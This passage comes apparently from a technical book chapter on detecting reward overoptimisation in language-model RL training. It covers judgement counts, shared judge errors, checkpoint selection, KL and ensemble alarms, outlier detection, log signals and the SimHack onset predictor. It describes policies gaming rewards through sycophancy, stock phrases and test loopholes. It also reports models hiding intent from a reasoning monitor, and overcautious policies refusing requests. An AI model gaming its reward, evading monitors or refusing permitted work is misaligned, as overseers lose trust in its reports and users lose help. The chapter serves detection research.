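Mahmoud and colleagues measure something similar for rubrics. At each checkpoint, they take the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous one and calculate the exploitation rate, which is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the training judge credits 200 new criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 130, the exploitation rate is 65 per cent. Like the ratio, the rate covers only recent changes, so the judge's errors on the untrained model don't obscure it. Requiring unanimity makes the estimate conservative. But the rate ignores criteria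 that the policy has stopped meeting, so it can't replace the gold score.

### How many judgements a checkpoint needs

The fall of 2 points in the invented example might be nothing but chance. Suppose the gold score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the checkpoint's response to one from a fixed opponent. To tell two true win rates p₁ and p₂ apart, each checkpoint needs about

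n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test at 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 per cent. For win rates of 60 and 55 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

Halving the difference requires about four times as many judgements, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The table also estimates how much time the judgements would take people and how much they would cost with a model. The time estimate allows ten minutes per judgement, the limit that Wen and colleagues set for checking a program. The cost estimate uses the prices that Yang and colleagues list for their gold judge, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and assumes 2,000 input and 500 output tokens per judgement.

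| Win rates to tell apart | Judgements per checkpoint | Human time | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 380 | 64 hours | $5 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 255 hours | $21 |
| 60% and 58% | 9,480 | 1,580 hours | $128 |

For 30 checkpoints, even the middle row would require 7,650 hours of human work, while the AI judge would cost about $620. Only an automated measure can realistically detect small declines at every checkpoint.

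Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because many verdicts won't change. Suppose the verdict differs on 20 per cent of prompts, with 12.5 per cent turning from wins to losses and 7.5 per cent from losses to wins. The win rate still falls by 5 points, but the variance per prompt is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975 instead of 0.4875, so about 620 prompts are enough.

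Judges can also compare the two checkpoints' responses directly, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did with snapshots of an assistant. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one policy beats a fixed opponent 60 per cent of the time and another beats it 55 per cent of the time, the first should beat the second in about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 750 judgements in total, whereas measuring each checkpoint's win rate against the fixed opponent takes 1,530 judgements per checkpoint.

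Collecting more verdicts on the same few prompts is a poor substitute for adding prompts. Fifteen judges marking 100 responses give 1,500 verdicts, but if the policy happens to do better on those 100 prompts than it would on others, the extra verdicts don't correct for that.

The formula applies to win-or-lose judgements. Mahmoud and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 300 prompts. With win-or-lose judgements, that many prompts would reliably reveal a drop from a 60 per cent win rate only if the drop were at least 11 points. Their score is probably much more precise, because it averages many criteria per response on a fixed set of prompts.

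Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. When a policy isn't changing, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level still shows a decline 2.5 per cent of the time. Over 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53 per cent. A developer should therefore wait for the decline to appear at a second checkpoint, or confirm it on new prompts, before ending an expensive run.

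### Errors that the proxy and the gold measure share

More judgements reduce random error, but they don't correct a mistake that both judges make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training makes a policy's answers sound more confident. True quality falls by 3 points, but the confident tone adds 12 points to the training judge's score and 8 to the gold judge's. The proxy score therefore rises by 9 and the gold score by 5. The ratio of gold gain to proxy gain is 0.56, which looks healthy, so the developer keeps training even though true quality has fallen.

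A panel of judges protects against this less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine language models made the same errors on items with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

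All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. With the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The criteria in a rubric can also be a source of shared error. As described earlier, judges without a rubric mostly preferred the base model to the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge. With the rubric, the same judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts.

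An outside benchmark didn't reveal this problem. The policy's HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint. About 90 per cent of the weight in the training rubrics went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, as did 76 per cent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics. HealthBench had different prompts and authors, but it missed much the same faults. A gold measure should therefore include some judgements of overall quality made without a rubric.

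Errors shared by the proxy and gold judges can also hide a complete failure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), proxy and gold scores rose together, but reading the responses showed that the policy was fooling the gold judge. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, was also vulnerable. Reading even a hundred responses from a late checkpoint takes little effort compared with the training run.

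### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers will usually keep the checkpoint with the highest gold score, but that score is likely to be too high. Suppose 30 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60 per cent, and the developer tests each with 1,530 independent judgements. The standard error is about 1.25 points. The highest of 30 normal draws averages 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear to win about 62.6 per cent of the time. Later checkpoints will then seem to have got worse, even though true quality has stayed flat.

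Yang and colleagues' peak is the highest of about 30 gold scores. On HealthBench-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter run without dropout peaked at 31.2 per cent and averaged 28.2 over steps 400 to 600, and part of that 3-point difference could come from selection. The fall of more than 20 points on ResearchQA is far too large for selection to explain. Yang and colleagues sensibly compared runs by their averages over steps 400 to 600 instead of their peaks.

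Selection favors checkpoints that benefit from the gold judge's biases as well as those that benefit from luck. If the judge overrates long answers, the checkpoint with the highest gold score will tend to be one that writes long answers. Choosing among checkpoints is a form of best-of-n sampling over whole policies instead of responses, and it turns the gold measure into another proxy. With 30 checkpoints, the optimization pressure is mild compared with hundreds of training steps, but it grows when developers also use the gold score to choose the KL penalty, the rubric and the reward model. Twenty runs with 30 checkpoints each give 600 candidates, and the highest of 600 draws averages about 3.1 standard errors above the mean.

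A fresh final test set corrects for the luck in the chosen checkpoint's score. Developers set aside prompts at the beginning, choose a checkpoint without looking at them, and then score only that checkpoint and the starting model on them. The checkpoint's luck on the earlier prompts doesn't carry over to the new ones, so in the example above its expected win rate returns to 60 per cent. Scoring only two policies also lets developers run a much more precise test. Testing two policies with 9,480 judgements each takes fewer than half as many judgements as testing 30 checkpoints with 1,530 each.

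New prompts don't remove the judge's bias toward long answers, so the final test should also use a different measure, preferably ratings from people who haven't seen the earlier scores. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results for the last checkpoint as well as the best one, which shows how much of a claimed improvement depends on stopping at the right moment.

The final set can be used only once. If the chosen checkpoint does badly on it and the developers pick another, they have used the set for selection, and they need new prompts to test the next candidate.

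## Detecting the exit without an independent measure

Judging checkpoints with a measure not used in the reward takes time and money, and some tasks have no good measure. Developers can also watch for warning signs that need only the policy, the reward model and the training logs. Most of these signs are easy to record, but none of them measures quality, so they can only show when quality needs checking.

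### KL divergence as an alarm

Most training programs already log the KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers built the proxy to score responses like the reference policy's, so its errors should increase as this divergence grows.

Gao and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since the gold reward peaked at a measurable divergence. But the position of the peak depended on the proxy and the optimiser, so a threshold from one set-up may be badly wrong in another. To set a useful threshold, a developer needs an earlier run with the same kind of reward and a gold score.

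The alarm also misses harmful changes that add little divergence. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with hardly any effect on the total, and that severe overoptimisation often occurs under strict KL limits. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 5 per cent of its responses, and training raises this to 50 per cent without changing anything else. The divergence is

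0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.95) ≈ 0.83 nats

A harmless change in phrasing can easily come to 5 nats over a long answer, six times as much as the flattery. An alarm set at 3 nats would go off for the phrasing but not for the flattery.

### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a sign of the exit that depends on the content of the responses. Developers score each new response with every model and record how much the scores differ. The models should agree where the training data determine the score, but their different starting points should lead them to different scores where they have to extrapolate.

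Raw scores can mislead, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its predictions. The alarm should therefore use each model's lead, which is the new response's score minus the score of the reference policy's response to the same prompt. Suppose three models give the new response 5, 3 and 1, and the reference response 3, 1 and −1. The scores differ widely, but every lead is 2. If all three models had given the reference response 3, the leads would be 2, 0 and −2, and the models would disagree about whether the policy had improved.

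The scores of Bai and colleagues' two reward models diverged, which was a warning of this kind but didn't establish that quality had begun to fall. Most other experiments used ensembles to supply the reward, so they provide little evidence about how long before a decline the warning would appear.

Disagreement within an ensemble is also a poor warning sign when the same ensemble supplies the reward. If training penalises disagreement, the policy learns to write responses that the models score similarly, so disagreement stays low whether or not the scores are right. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the models can share an error, in which case their scores don't diverge.

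### Uncertainty from the reward model's last layer

Running several reward models is expensive. AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation) estimates uncertainty from a single one. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. The more training responses have a large number in some position, the more accurately the data determine that position's weight. For a response with embedding e, the uncertainty is

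U = √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over the reward model's training responses

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps M invertible. Linear regression uses essentially the same formula for the standard error of a prediction.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the first for prose answers and the second for tables. The training data contain 99 prose answers with embedding (1, 0) and three tables with embedding (0, 1). With λ = 1, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new prose answer then has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and a new table has √(1/4) = 0.5. If the policy switches from prose to tables, the average uncertainty rises fivefold, even if no one anticipated the switch.

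In the AdvPO experiments on dialogue and summarization, the uncertainty estimate was used mainly as part of a training method that guards against reward errors within that uncertainty. Its value as an early warning is less clear.

The main weakness is that the calculation doesn't account for errors in the embedding. If the network gives a careful answer and a confidently wrong one nearly the same embedding, both get the same low uncertainty. More data from annotators who like a confident tone would lower the uncertainty further without correcting the score.

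### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for individual responses that differ from what the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. They train the reward model to compress each response into a representation that keeps what predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. They then represent the reference policy's responses in the same way and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the representations vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation h is

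D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A departure counts for more in a direction where the reference policy's responses vary little. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. The points (4, 1) and (1, 4) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but D² is 16/4 + 1/1 = 5 for the first point and 1/4 + 16/1 = 16.25 for the second.

If the reference representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance of at least D. In two dimensions this probability is exp(−D²/2), or about 8 per cent for the first point and 0.03 per cent for the second. With a threshold of 1 per cent, only the second is an outlier.

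The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers, so 30 outliers in 200 responses give a MOP of 15 per cent. About 1 per cent of the reference policy's own responses would fall below the threshold by chance, so two outliers in 200 are not unusual.

Miao and colleagues report that reward-hacked responses were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal responses from trained policies stayed close to the reference policy's. They propose using MOP to decide when to stop training and to choose training settings. But GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses, so an exploit that GPT-4 missed would not have counted against the method.

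MOP can also miss a change in how often the policy gives each kind of response. Suppose 5 per cent of the reference policy's responses are polite refusals, and the trained policy politely refuses every request. Each refusal resembles responses the reference policy already gave, so MOP may hardly change. KL divergence would be at least log 20 ≈ 3 nats, which is easy to detect. Bai and colleagues' early policies were overcautious in a similar way.

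### Unfamiliar responses are not always bad ones

All four signs detect novelty or uncertainty, so a policy that found a new and better way to explain something could set off all of them. They also miss confident errors about familiar responses, such as the overrating of response C in the three-response example.

In Dai and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the proxy disagreed with the gold model on 24.1 per cent of pairs with familiar responses and 41.9 per cent of pairs with unfamiliar ones. If four fifths of a checkpoint's responses were familiar, 100 pairs would include about 19 errors on familiar responses and about 8 on unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss 70 per cent of these errors, and most of the responses it flagged would be ones the proxy had ranked correctly.

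A stress test avoids part of this problem by examining what affects the reward. Wang and colleagues' survey describes Evaluator Stress Tests, in which researchers edit the policy's responses during training. Some edits change only the formatting and others damage the content. Suppose that early in training, removing the headings lowers a response's reward by 0.02 points and deleting a key fact lowers it by 0.20. Later, removing the headings lowers it by 0.15 and deleting a key fact by 0.05. The later policy's score depends much more on its headings. The test also works on familiar responses, but only for features that somebody thought to edit.

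Any of these signs becomes less trustworthy once it is part of the reward. The same survey describes an experiment in which a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only its actions. When training also optimised against the monitor, models could learn to hide their intent in the reasoning and keep exploiting the environment. Miao and colleagues also propose penalising a large Mahalanobis distance during training. A developer who does this can no longer treat a low MOP as good evidence that the model isn't hacking the reward.

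### Signs in the training logs

Rising response length is the best-known sign of the exit in the logs, because reward models often favour long answers. But length also rises when a policy learns to reason more thoroughly, and Khatri and colleagues found that longer responses raised the level that maths training could reach. A better check is to compare early and late responses of similar length. If average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.62, but responses of 200 to 300 words scored 0.50 at both checkpoints, the policy may have gained reward only by writing more.

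Repetition across prompts is easier to interpret. When CHERRL's judge was biased towards particular words, the policy learned to end medical answers with a "feel free" phrase and to use the word "empower" in its answers on the other dataset. A program that lists the phrases whose frequency has grown most since training began could find both habits without being given the bias in advance. It wouldn't find a habit with no fixed wording, such as overstating confidence.

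Falling entropy is mainly a sign of training collapse, but it also occurs in healthy runs. Tai and colleagues, who trained the *Long-MDR* search agent described earlier, therefore diagnose collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward plateaus. This rule can't detect overoptimisation, because reward is still rising when it happens.

The spread of rewards within a group can rise and then fall as an exploit becomes more common. Suppose the honest scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, and an exploit uncorrelated with those scores adds 0.5. When half the responses contain the exploit, the standard deviation is √(0.15² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.29. When all of them contain it, the standard deviation returns to 0.15. A useful new skill would produce the same rise and fall, so the spread can show that the responses are changing, but somebody has to read them to find out how.

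If the reward has several parts, such as a correctness score and a formatting bonus, developers should log each part separately so they can see immediately which one is rising. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking the components first when reward rises and test performance falls. In one of the runs behind that book, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

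One sign is inside the policy and is almost as easy to measure. According to the survey, the numbers in the policy's final layer shrink sharply relative to the reference policy's as reward hacking develops. The original research interprets this as a sign that the policy has begun to ignore the prompt and rely on a template.

### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, tested whether a language-model agent could identify an unknown shortcut from training logs. The logs given to the agent contain the prompts, responses, rubrics, training steps and total rewards, but not the clean score or the added bonus. The agent samples responses from across the run and guesses what shortcut the policy has learned. It then writes code to measure how common that shortcut is at different steps and narrows down when it began to spread.

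The table compares its estimates with the reference onsets from the rule in the previous section. It also includes two general coding agents and a simpler monitor that reads the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed steps.

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Detection agent | Coding agent, Claude Opus | Coding agent, Claude Haiku | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 490 | 332 |
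| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 150 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 331 | 283 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | 100 | none |
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | 101 | none |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | 158 | none |

The detection agent's errors total 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. The layout run, in which the change was gradual, accounts for 82 of them. The errors total 11 steps when measured from the nearest end of each interval. A general coding agent using the same language model had errors totalling 198 steps, or 80 when measured from the intervals, so the specialised procedure seems to help. Each analysis cost about five cents.

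The detection agent placed the onset before the reference interval twice, by 5 and 6 steps. The coding agents made much larger errors in that direction. The Haiku agent was 302 steps too early in dating self-praise on HealthBench because it detected longer responses, and the Opus agent was 180 steps too early in dating the layout bias because it detected more elaborate formatting. The coding agents' dates may be partly right, because the policy could have been exploiting one of the ordinary judge's own biases, and the reference onset covers only the bias that the researchers added.

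We don't know how often the detection agent would raise a false alarm on a run without exploitation, because all six runs in the test contained it. The test left out the two CHERRL runs that had none. The agent can report that it found nothing, but that answer would have been wrong on every run in the test.

The agent also analysed finished runs, so it could compare early responses with late ones in which the shortcut was obvious. The results therefore show that it can date an onset afterwards, which helps a developer choose a checkpoint, but not that it would have given a warning during the run. With a limit on its tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run. In one development trial with a different language model, it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and reported step 631 instead of 116.

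It was less reliable at describing a problem than at dating it. On HealthBench, where the bias was towards particular words, it named growing length as the problem, although its evidence included the phrase the bias favoured. Each test run also had only one bias, and a large one. Shrinking the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 on HealthBench delayed the onset from step 91 to step 133, so the smaller, overlapping biases of a real judge would probably emerge more slowly and be harder to identify.

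### Predicting the onset before training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict exploitation before a run begins. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses exploit the reward. Quality might begin to fall much earlier.

One study trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't show it, so the model can write its own, easier test and get full marks.

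Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the onset than policies that exploited it less. With the same starting policy, the time of onset also changed substantially with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. It also differed between runs with identical settings.

Part of the reason is that training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has sampled it. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains the exploit and each training step covers 16 problems. The chance that a step produces at least one exploit is 23 per cent with 16 responses per problem and 64 per cent with 64. Deng and colleagues found that more responses per problem could make the onset earlier. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems left until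 last yield few correct solutions to compete with the exploit.

SimHack simulates this process without training a network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from those probabilities and computes their advantages as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, using what it has learned from real runs about how problems influence one another. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets.

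Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 per cent on average, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the onset varies by chance.

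In one of the eight set-ups, both methods had an error of zero. The most likely explanation is that no run reached the onset, since the researchers recorded the last training step in such cases. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent. A cautious developer would also care more about early onsets than typical ones. The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at estimating the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset.

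The predictions were still useful. The researchers designed new orders for the problems, picked four that did well in the simulator, and trained with them. On average, the onset came 96.6 per cent later than with four ordinary orders, so training could continue for almost twice as long. But one of the ordinary orders put the most exploitable problems first, which may have made the improvement look larger. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator can save computation once a developer has more than a few set-ups to compare.

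SimHack still needs an independent measure. Its simulator learned from runs in which Deng and colleagues had used a full set of tests to identify exploits, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody can detect. The new run must also use problems from the same pool.

### Telling the three failures apart

The table gives the typical pattern for each kind of failure. Individual runs can differ, especially in entropy and KL divergence.

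| | Saturation | Training collapse | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Levels off | Falls, or levels off early | Keeps rising |
| True reward | Levels off too | Falls or levels off too | Rises, peaks, then falls |
| Entropy | Falls gradually, then steadies | Drops quickly towards zero, or swings wildly | No reliable pattern |
| KL divergence | Grows slowly | Stalls if exploration has stopped, jumps if training is unstable | Usually keeps growing |
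| Reward spread within groups | Shrinks as most responses succeed | Often close to zero from early on | May widen as an exploit spreads, then shrinks |
| Response | Stop, or add new and harder problems | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the training settings | Return to the best checkpoint and fix the reward before continuing |

Training collapse is the easiest to recognise from the logs. But Tai and colleagues remedied it partly by rewarding entropy more strongly, which could make overoptimisation worse, because a policy that explores more has more chances to find an exploit. The report on *Kevin* suggests that adding harder problems to a saturated run can also lead to exploits if the checker has a loophole.

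Without the row for true reward, the pattern for overoptimisation could equally fit a run that is going well. A rise in outliers, a new stock phrase or a sudden widening of the reward spread is therefore a reason to pause training, score the checkpoints on either side of the change with an independent measure, and read some of the responses.
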